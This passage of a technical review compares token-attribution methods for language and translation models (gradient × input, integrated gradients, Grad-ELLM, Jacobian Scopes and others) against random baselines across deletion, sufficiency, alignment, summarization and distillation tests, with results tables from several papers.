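| Gradient × input | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
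| Integrated gradients | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Most of the remaining results were indistinguishable from random, but gradient × input was significantly worse than random in six of its 36 comparisons. On the longer outputs of the OPT models, integrated gradients didn't differ significantly from random scores in any of 12 comparisons. ReAGent was the only method that beat random scores throughout.

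Some of the margins are suspiciously large. Zhao and Shan report each result as the logarithm of its ratio to the random result, and ReAGent reached 7.56 on Soft-NC for LongRA with the larger GPT-2. If the logarithm is natural, ReAGent's result was about 1,900 times the random one. A Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the random maps must have barely changed the output, which would happen if they removed very few tokens.

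### Maps that keep more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Xin Huang and Antoni Chan, identifies the underlying flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC. A map with higher scores keeps more words in Soft-NS and removes more words in Soft-NC, so it can improve its result on either metric without ranking the words any better. In the extreme case, a map that gives every word a score of 1 doesn't show which words matter, but it gets a perfect 1 on both metrics. Soft-NS keeps the entire input, so the output doesn't change, and Soft-NC removes the entire input.

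Setting the earlier word counts for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb movie reviews beside the Soft-NS results shows the effect on real maps:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

Random scores beat all three standard gradient methods, but they also kept about four times as many words.

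Huang and Chan correct this by fixing the expected share of words, $\pi$, that every map keeps in Soft-NS or removes in Soft-NC. They raise each score to a power $\alpha$ and choose $\alpha$ separately for each map so that the average score equals $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, a map with scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps 1.2 of four words on average, while one with scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 keeps 3. Both keep two words on average if $\alpha = 0.46$ for the first map, which changes its scores to roughly 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, and $\alpha = 2.5$ for the second, which changes its scores to roughly 0.77, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41. The order within each map doesn't change, and the first map still separates its top word more sharply from the rest, so it can score better on the test if that word matters.

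The corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and each point on the curve is the average of 15 random draws.

### Corrected results

The table gives averages over five tasks, where higher is better.

| Method | π-Soft-NS, Llama 3.1 8B | π-Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 3.1 8B | π-Soft-NC, Mistral 7B |
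| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Gradient norm | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |

Every gradient method beats random scores on sufficiency for both models. The gradient methods also beat random scores on comprehensiveness for Llama, but on Mistral integrated gradients only ties with random scores, and gradient × input and the gradient norm fall slightly below them. This reverses the pattern in Zhao and Shan's uncorrected results, where gradient methods did much better on comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) than on sufficiency (Soft-NS). ReAGent also no longer leads, although Huang and Chan ran it with fewer steps to save time.

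The π-Soft-NC results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The model answers with one word in the first three tasks and writes a longer text in the last two.

| Task | Llama: gradient × input | Llama: integrated gradients | Llama: random | Mistral: gradient × input | Mistral: integrated gradients | Mistral: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.420 |
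| SST2 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.384 | 0.435 | 0.466 |
| BoolQ | 2.195 | 2.153 | 1.888 | 0.491 | 0.474 | 0.403 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| WikiBio | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.663 | 0.482 | 0.578 | 0.615 |

Gradient maps beat random scores on both models for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but do worse than random on both for SST2, a set of single sentences from movie reviews. On the longer texts, both gradient methods clearly beat random scores with Llama, but both do worse than random on WikiBio with Mistral. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, integrated gradients fell below random scores on both tasks with longer outputs, while the gradient norm stayed above them.

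Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three one-word tasks. When they added a review's words back in order of score, Llama's answer returned much sooner with gradient maps than with random ones. The deletion test was less informative, and on both sets of reviews integrated gradients and the gradient norm did slightly worse in it than random scores.

Redundancy could explain why keeping words gives better results than removing them. Suppose a 100-word review contains four words that would each be enough for the model to answer "Positive", and a map ranks two of them in its top ten. If we keep only the top ten words, the answer stays the same, while ten random words would include at least one of the four only about a third of the time. If we remove the top ten instead, the other two remain and the answer doesn't change, just as it usually wouldn't after removing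 ten random words.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They replaced tokens with zero vectors and measured Llama 3.1 8B's probability for the correct next token. In the disruption test they removed the highest-scored tokens, so a lower probability is better. In the recovery test they kept only those tokens, so a higher probability is better.

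| Method | SQuAD: disruption | SQuAD: recovery | IMDb: disruption | IMDb: recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Gradient × input | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |

In SQuAD, the answer to each question is a short phrase in a passage. Removing the right phrase usually ruins the prediction, and integrated gradients beats random scores by a wide margin both when keeping tokens and when removing them. In movie reviews, where the evidence is spread out, its lead is 6.5 points when keeping tokens but only 3.1 when removing them. The plain gradient is close to random or worse on both datasets.

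Jantsch and colleagues also subtract disruption from recovery to get a total. For random scores, this total should be near zero, because keeping a random 30% of the tokens is the same experiment as removing a random 70%. But on a third dataset, Known 1000, which contains factual prompts, random scores had a total of 8.56. The totals for the plain gradient (10.80) and gradient × input (8.69) are therefore hard to distinguish from noise or from the effect of an uneven choice of how many tokens to remove.

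Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average on π-Soft-NC for both models in their main experiments. It works inside the attention layers. If $o$ is a layer's attention output at the last position and $v_i$ is token $i$'s value vector, the token's score in that layer is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_c}\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $z$ is the explained logit and $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. If $\lambda_i$ were the actual attention weight, this would be gradient × input for the token's contribution to $o$, with negative scores set to zero. Grad-ELLM instead uses the more even weights mentioned earlier, which are the raw attention scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

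Grad-ELLM's lead should be discounted somewhat because Huang and Chan tuned the method on the same test they used for the comparison. Grad-ELLM adds up scores from between 1 and 32 layers, and they chose the best number for each dataset and model. The lead also depends on how the model responds to the removal. When they kept the attention weights from the original input, Grad-ELLM scored 0.500 on comprehensiveness for Llama, behind gradient × input (0.523) and integrated gradients (0.511) but ahead of random scores (0.466).

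### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues found much larger gaps between gradient maps and random scores. Their method, Jacobian Scopes, starts from the model's last hidden state $y$, which a matrix $W$ turns into logits, $z = Wy$. A small change in the embedding of token $t$ changes $y$ by $J_t$ times that change, where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives $\partial y / \partial e_t$. The user picks a direction $v$ in the space of $y$, and the token's score is

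$$\lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert$$

This is the most that a small change in the embedding can move $y$ along $v$, per unit of change. A single backward pass from $v \cdot y$, with $v$ held constant, gives the scores for all tokens.

| Variant | Direction $v$ | What it explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row of $W$ | The target's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small step changes the next-token distribution most | The whole distribution |
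| Temperature Scope | $y$ itself, scaled to length 1 | The length of $y$, as a measure of confidence |

Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm of a logit. Fisher Scope has to use second derivatives because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed distributions is zero when nothing has changed. That is its minimum, so its gradient there is zero too. The curvature isn't zero, and it has an exact formula:

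$$F = W^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W$$

Fisher Scope uses the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. On LLaMA 3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity, but including up to 256 directions improved the deletion results only slightly.

Temperature Scope relies on a longer $y$ making the distribution sharper. If two words have logits of 2 and 0, doubling the length of $y$ raises the first word's probability from 0.88 to 0.98. However, $y$ has already passed through the final normalization layer, and with RMS normalization its length can vary only because the layer's learned weights differ between entries. Length is therefore an incomplete measure of confidence, which also depends on the direction of $y$.

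The tests covered three model families, each in two sizes from 1 to 4 billion parameters. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage of at least 50 words. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation after reading the German original and the rest of the translation. The attribution scores in both tests therefore explain the prediction of one token. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability.

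The table shows the area under the curve of these falls, so higher is better.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, translation | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
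| LLaMA 3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
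| Gemma 3 1B, translation | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

Every method beats random scores in every row, usually by a factor of at least three. If the area formula takes the removed shares as fractions, the log-probability in the first row fell on average by 8.8 nats with Fisher Scope and by 1.7 with random scores. Removing the tokens that Fisher Scope ranks highest would then make the correct word thousands of times less likely.

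Integrated gradients, with 20 steps and a zero reference, is clearly worse than gradient × input in six of the 12 rows and about equal in five. It is better only on translation with Gemma 3 4B, where it is also the best method overall. Liu and colleagues blame the distortion near the zero reference described earlier, which inflates the scores of the first few tokens. A LAMBADA passage may have only 60 or 70 tokens, so 5% is three or four tokens, and the first few tokens could fill all of those places because of their inflated scores.

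Liu and colleagues also compared the best of their three variants with the best existing method in each row. Theirs was significantly better in ten of the 12 rows, worse in one and not clearly different in one. Picking the best of three variants using the same passages slightly favours their method. The advantages are consistent but mostly small. For example, both methods score about 1.3 for LLaMA 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, with a difference of 0.036.

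### Scores that ignore the target

The test measures the probability of the correct token. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope never use that token's identity, yet in most rows they match or beat the methods that do. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the input tokens that change the whole output distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. This is plausible for the two datasets, where most of the context points to the same ending.

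The methods that use the target were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. All three differentiate a raw logit, which includes any shift common to all logits, while Fisher Scope removes that shift. With only two words in the vocabulary, $y$ and $f$, the formula for $F$ reduces to

$$F = p\,(1-p)\,(w_y - w_f)(w_y - w_f)^{\top}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_f$ are the two words' rows of $W$. The Fisher direction is then $w_y - w_f$, so Fisher Scope gives the same map as the gradient norm of the contrast $z_y - z_f$. Some of its success may therefore be further evidence for contrasts. Adding log-probability or contrastive gradients to the comparison would show how much of its advantage comes from this. The common shift can't explain everything, however, since Temperature Scope doesn't remove it in the same way and still did best on Qwen.

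Liu and colleagues also took norms for every method, which handicaps the methods that use the target. Their versions of gradient × input and integrated gradients both use the length of the elementwise products. Knowing the target is most useful for separating tokens that support it from tokens that oppose it, and a norm discards that information. Suppose one phrase in a prompt favours "Paris" and another favours "London". Removing the second phrase makes "Paris" more likely, so a signed map for "Paris" would give that phrase a negative score, while both Fisher Scope and the gradient norm might rank it near the top.

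Scores that ignore the target always fail the token-swap check, because they give the same map for every target word. They are still useful when many continuations would be acceptable.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A large fall in probability doesn't necessarily mean that the removed words were important. The fall may partly reflect how the model responds to an unfamiliar input, such as a prompt with a fifth of its embeddings set to zero. This out-of-distribution objection also applies to the reference inputs of integrated gradients. Deleting tokens leaves broken sentences, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations substitute other tokens to keep the length stable. Inputs with substituted tokens can be just as unfamiliar to the model.

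Liu and colleagues repeated their test with padding tokens in place of zero vectors. On LLaMA and Qwen, their methods still came out ahead of the others. On Gemma, the results changed considerably:

| Model, dataset and replacement | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA, zeros | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA, padding | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
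| Gemma 3 4B, translation, zeros | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation, padding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

When zeros replace the removed input, gradient × input is more than twice as good as integrated gradients on the smaller model. When padding replaces it, the two methods are practically equal, and integrated gradients no longer has its one clear advantage, which was on the larger model. Both tests use the same attribution maps, so the differences come entirely from the replacement.

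Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable altered sentences are under Gemma-2b. They first calculated the improbability of 200 ordinary movie-review sentences and set a threshold that 1% of them exceeded. They then altered 10% to 50% of the words in each sentence. The table shows the share of altered sentences above the threshold when the words were selected by gradient norm.

| How they altered the words | Gemma trained on the task | General instruction-tuned Gemma |
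| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted them | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Put a mask token in their place | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Blocked attention to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Had Pythia 1.4B rewrite them | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Nearly all the masked sentences were improbable under the general model, while the rewritten ones were about as probable as the originals. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the model trained on the task is less sensitive to altered inputs. But they also cite earlier work showing that such training weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize odd text. The near-zero figures may therefore show only that this model is poor at detecting altered inputs, which could still affect its predictions.

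### Rewriting instead of removing

To avoid strange inputs, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a separate language model as an editor. Each training example contained a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, then the text's label, then the original text. The editor thus learned to fill gaps to suit a given label. In the masking test described earlier, they had the editor fill the gaps to suit the opposite label, and masked another 10% of the tokens each time the model being tested kept its original answer, up to 50%.

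The table shows the average percentage masked (lower is better) with Pythia 1.4B as the editor. Erasure scores each token by zeroing it and measuring the change in output. AG-News has four news topics as labels, so the editor's target is the label the model ranks second.

| Model and dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Erasure | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
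| Trained on the task, SST-2 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 45.7 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the task, IMDB | 29.1 | 36.1 | 43.3 | 32.7 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the task, AG-News | 42.9 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, IMDB | 42.1 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, AG-News | 46.6 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 44.9 |

On reviews, the gradient norm beats random scores by 11 to 15 percentage points when the model was trained on that task, but by only about three points for the general model. On AG-News, no method consistently beats random scores for the general model. Integrated gradients stays close to random in most rows, perhaps because of the normalization and step-count problems noted earlier.

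The differences are small partly because masking was capped at 50%. An average of 45% means that most reviews needed the maximum, and many may not have changed label even then. The editor is also weaker at some tasks than others. It can make a positive review negative by changing a few adjectives, but it may have to rewrite half of a sports story to turn it into a business story, whichever words the map highlighted.

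The counterfactual test also differs from deletion in what it measures. The editor can write anything in a gap, so a map does well if it finds places where some replacement would change the answer. In "The acting is good", for example, changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the meaning, but that doesn't mean "is" caused the original prediction. This test suits the gradient norm, which measures sensitivity in any direction. Gradient × input comes closer to estimating the effect of zeroing, which Liu and colleagues use in their main test.

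Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that three different editors ranked the attribution methods similarly. For the general model, the rankings from deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention agreed poorly with the editors' rankings and with one another. The agreement among the editors makes their results more dependable than those from any single kind of removal, although all three editors learned the same gap-filling task and could share the same biases.

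### Why the rankings change

The rank of integrated gradients varied widely between tests. It was the best gradient method for Llama 3.1 8B in Jantsch and colleagues' test, the worst for LLaMA 3.2 3B in Liu and colleagues' test, and close to random in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test. The tests used different models, but they also differed in nearly every other way. Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or review, so inflated scores at the very start of the prompt couldn't affect the result. Liu and colleagues allowed removals anywhere in the text.

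Gemma 3's architecture could also matter, because most of its attention layers attend only to nearby tokens and one in six attends to the whole text. Liu and colleagues suggest this could affect plain and integrated gradients differently, especially in translation, where the German words are far from the English word they help to predict. But the padding results weaken this explanation, because the advantage of integrated gradients on Gemma disappeared when only the replacement changed.

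Choosing a method from a published ranking is therefore risky. It is safer to compare the candidates with random scores on the model and task in question, using at least two kinds of replacement and testing both removing the top tokens and keeping only them. Computing time is rarely an obstacle for short answers. In Huang and Chan's tests on IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, gradient × input took 0.6 seconds per example, integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.5 seconds, and a method that zeroes the tokens one at a time took 45 seconds.

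There is much less evidence for longer outputs. Jantsch, Liu, Kamahi and their colleagues all explain a single token or label, so TellMeWhy and WikiBio are the only tasks here with both longer texts and random scores for comparison. On those tasks, gradient methods mostly beat random scores with GPT models and Llama 3.1 8B on comprehensiveness, but did no better with most OPT models and had mixed results with Mistral. Even these tests check one prediction at a time, at every fifth token, so they don't show whether a single attribution map can explain a whole response. The deletion results reported earlier for CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace cover whole sentences and long reasoning, but they compare attribution methods with one another, not with random scores.

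## Tests on translation, summarization and speech models

Bilingual readers can mark which source word each output word translates, and a translation model's attribution map can be checked against those marks. In later tests on encoder-decoder models, researchers deleted text from news articles, gave the maps to a second model, or compared attention weights with attribution maps of audio. Some of these tests measure faithfulness, others measure plausibility, and one measures usefulness, meaning how much a map helps with another task.

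### Word alignment

Word alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Programs such as GIZA++ and fast-align estimate these links statistically from large collections of translated sentences. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) tested whether gradients could recover the links from a neural translation model. They linked each output word to the source word with the highest gradient score and compared these links with human annotations.

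The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Let $A$ be the proposed links, $S$ the links that annotators marked as sure, and $P$ the links they marked as at least possible:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If each output word has exactly one correct link and the method proposes one, the error rate is the share of proposed links that are wrong. Guessing at random in a 20-word sentence would then give an error rate of 95%.

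Ding and colleagues applied gradient × input to the output word's probability and compared it with an older unsigned score, the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries. The table gives error rates for German-to-English translation, using fixed-response scoring with the human translation.

| Method | Convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
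| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Mean absolute gradient, SmoothGrad | 40.7% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Gradient × input | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

On the same sentences, fast-align had an error rate of 28.4% and GIZA++ 21.0%. Plain gradient × input was by far the worst method on the transformer, but averaging it over 30 noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) cut its error rate by more than half. Averaging attention weights over noisy copies made them slightly worse, so adding noise doesn't by itself reduce errors. SmoothGrad also did much better than gradient × input in Ding and Koehn's later agreement test.

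The smoothed maps gave better alignments even though they were flatter. On the transformer, the average entropy (not normalized here) rose from 1.91 to 2.76. Doubling the noise raised it only slightly further, to 2.85, but made the alignment almost random in the example that Ding and colleagues show. Entropy alone was therefore not enough to judge the quality of a map.

Alignment tests measure plausibility. GIZA++ had the lowest error rate without using the translation model, so a low error rate can't show that a map is faithful to that model. A faithful map can also score badly. To translate "bank" in "the bank of the river" into German, a model has to choose between *Ufer* (riverside) and *Bank* (financial institution). If the model uses "river" to make that choice, a faithful map for *Ufer* may rank "river" above "bank", and the alignment test would count that as an error. The human translation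 may also contain words to which the model gave low probability.

Ding and colleagues advise against benchmarking attributions on word alignment, because the alignments are ambiguous, and suggest subject-verb agreement instead. They also point out that the model computes its cross-attention weights before it predicts the next word, so the weights are the same whichever word we want to explain. Cross-attention therefore always fails the token-swap check.

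### Relevance maps for an LSTM summarizer

Most words in a summary have no single counterpart in the article, so saliency maps can't be checked against a word alignment. In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) checked their maps by deleting text instead. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention and computed one map for each of the first 50 words of a summary.

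For each article, the 50 maps were almost identical. The maps for "the" and "investigation", 23 words apart in one summary, highlighted the same words of the article, although the attention weights changed greatly from word to word. Neither map highlighted "video", which the summary kept repeating. Blocking the relevance flowing through attention changed the maps very little. Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the decoder received most of its information directly from the encoder and that attention only slightly changed how it used that information.

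The propagation rule could also have made the maps alike. Where the network multiplies information by a gate or an attention weight, the rule passes all the relevance to the information and none to the gate or weight. Words therefore receive no relevance for their effect on where the decoder attends at each step.

Tuckey and colleagues tested faithfulness by averaging the absolute scores over the 50 maps and deleting the highest-ranked words from the article. They compared the model's new summary with the one it wrote when they deleted the lowest-ranked words instead. For one article, deleting the top words reduced the summary to a string of unknown-word tokens, while deleting the bottom 7% left it readable and on topic. For another article, the two deletions damaged the summary about equally, even though its map looked no worse than the first article's.

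The model writes a new summary after each deletion, so this test includes influence that passes through earlier output words, which fixed-response scoring misses. But its control, deleting the lowest-ranked words, is weak. If those words are mostly commas and articles, a map can pass just by ranking content words above them. Deleting random words would be a harder comparison. Tuckey and colleagues judged the summaries by eye and didn't report how many maps passed. They averaged absolute scores because this seemed to give the best results.

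### Which words of a summary depend on the article

Some words in a summary hardly depend on the article. After "Barack", for example, a language model will write "Obama" with almost any article. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) therefore identified which words depended on the article before computing attributions for them. For each token of a summary by BART, they compared the full model's next-token distribution with those of two models that received only the summary's prefix: BART before its training on summaries, and the trained summarizer without the article. They measured the distance between two distributions as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 2.

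The table shows the results for XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries.

| Which prefix-only model came close to the full model | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Neither, so the token needed the article | 69.6% |
| Both | 17.6% |
| Only BART before training on summaries | 2.5% |
| Only the trained summarizer | 2.1% |

The other 8% fell between these groups. The tokens that only the trained summarizer could predict included phrases memorized from its training data, such as "in our series of letters from African journalists".

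For about a sixth of the tokens, then, an attribution map of the article explains very little. Inseq's default rescaling would hide this because it makes every row sum to one. However, a close match with a prefix-only model shows only that the article wasn't needed, not that the full model ignored it, a limitation Xu and Durrett acknowledge.

They then tested the attribution maps for tokens that did need the article. They showed the model only the highest-scored tokens or sentences, or hid those and showed the rest. With the prefix unchanged, they measured the negative log-probability of the token that the full model had generated, which averages 4.61 with no article and 0.92 with the whole article. Showing the text that the token depends on should lower this value, and hiding that text should raise it. Occlusion scores a token by masking it and measuring the change in probability. "Opening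 text" selects tokens or sentences from the start of the article.

| Method | Show 8 tokens | Hide 8 tokens | Show 1 sentence | Hide 1 sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.86 | 1.94 | 2.99 | 1.04 |
| Opening text | 3.51 | 1.09 | 2.61 | 1.27 |
| Occlusion | 2.84 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 1.86 |
| Attention | 2.76 | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.59 |
| Gradient × input | 2.63 | 2.48 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | 2.70 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

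This test measures faithfulness. Both gradient methods clearly beat random selection in all four columns. If the logarithms are natural, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 19% when it sees one sentence chosen by integrated gradients, compared with 5% for a random sentence and 40% for the whole article. Xu and Durrett conclude that integrated gradients did best in every evaluation. That is true on average, but occlusion did better when they hid one or two sentences or showed three or four.

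Hiding eight random tokens of the article made a difference, while hiding the first eight made almost none. Articles often repeat the information in their opening, whereas scattered masks interrupt many phrases, so part of the loss in the "hide" columns may come from damage to the text rather than missing evidence. With 16 tokens hidden, random selection reached 2.89, close to occlusion at 2.98, while integrated gradients reached 3.46.

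Both directions are needed because a word can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. In one example, a summary began with "David" and the model had to predict "Cameron". Showing the model only the text around "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking "minister" in the full article left it at 0.99.

Ranking sentences one by one can also miss sentences that matter only in combination. For one sports article, the model gave the next token of the summary a probability of at most 0.16 when it saw any single sentence, but 0.71 when it saw two sentences together. Xu and Durrett found pairs that raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any single sentence in 6.0% of cases on XSum and 16.7% on CNN/Daily Mail, which has longer summaries.

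### Giving the maps to a second translation model

In a March 2026 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether attribution maps are useful, on the premise that a map that captures how one translation model works should help another model translate. The teacher models were Marian-MT (74 million parameters) and mBART (610 million). For every sentence pair, the researchers used Inseq to compute how strongly each source token influenced each token of the human translation, then rescaled the scores for each output token to run from 0 to 1.

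A student model with Marian-MT's architecture was trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs and their attribution maps. Its encoder used the maps to modify the attention scores before the softmax. At test time, the student translated new source sentences using their maps. The translations were scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short word sequences.

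One method in the study, Value Zeroing, replaces a token's value vector with zeros inside attention and measures how much the representation at the output position changes. Another, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. A third, layer gradient × activation, is gradient × input computed at the encoder's last layer instead of at the embeddings.

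The table shows the change in BLEU compared with a student that received no maps. Students that received maps multiplied their attention scores by them, which generally worked better than adding the two, averaging them or replacing the scores with the map. All translations were into English, and the students without maps scored about 26 BLEU from German, 27 from French and 41 from Arabic.

| Method | Marian, German | Marian, French | Marian, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
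| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | +20.0 | +28.8 | +25.6 | +12.9 | +32.6 | +32.7 |
| Value Zeroing | +19.9 | +27.1 | +27.9 | +25.3 | +35.9 | +33.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | +11.8 | +15.1 | +16.7 | +6.2 | +15.8 | +18.9 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.6 | +13.1 | +13.4 | +2.7 | +10.4 | +12.8 |
| DeepLIFT | +8.3 | +10.7 | +13.4 | +2.4 | +11.0 | +13.6 |
| Gradient norm | +8.0 | +10.9 | +13.4 | +2.3 | +10.9 | +13.8 |
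| Gradient × input | +7.9 | +10.6 | +13.2 | +2.1 | +10.4 | +13.0 |
| Gradient SHAP | +3.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 | −1.2 | +5.6 | +7.6 |

Gains of 20 or 30 BLEU points are very large for translation. They are possible because the maps come from the correct translation and reveal much about it, including its length and which source word each output token corresponds to. BLEU rewards correct word order, much of which can be inferred from a clear alignment. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods.

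Random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points, and nearly diagonal ones by three to four. The real maps therefore contain useful information, but it needn't be about the teacher. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying the Overlap*, three members of the same team (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) gave the student a control mask made without any translation model. The mask marked every pair of source and target words with the same part of speech, such as two nouns.

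| BLEU | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No map | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient norm | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Same part of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

The part-of-speech masks beat every attribution method on two of the four language pairs. They had an advantage because they could mark several links per word, while the attribution masks kept only the strongest. Even so, a mask can be very useful to the student without being faithful to any model.

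The 2026 study tried to measure faithfulness more directly by having the student reproduce the teacher's translation instead of the human one. With Marian-MT as the teacher, the best maps raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4 for German and from 53.4 to 83.0 for French. The methods ranked in much the same order as before, but the maps were still computed from the text the student had to produce, so they leaked the same kind of information.

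### Why attention-like maps may have an advantage

The ranking also depends on where the student receives the map. Most maps made the student worse when applied to cross-attention, even though cross-attention has the same source-to-output layout and so seems the natural place for them. When maps were applied by multiplication on French, integrated gradients gave the largest gain, 4.7 points, while attention lost 7.2. On Arabic, most methods lost more than 11 points.

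Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the fixed map no longer matches the student's output once the wording departs from the human translation. This mismatch would explain the losses and may also favour maps with less precise alignments. The ranking from a test of faithfulness shouldn't reverse when the student uses the same map in another layer.

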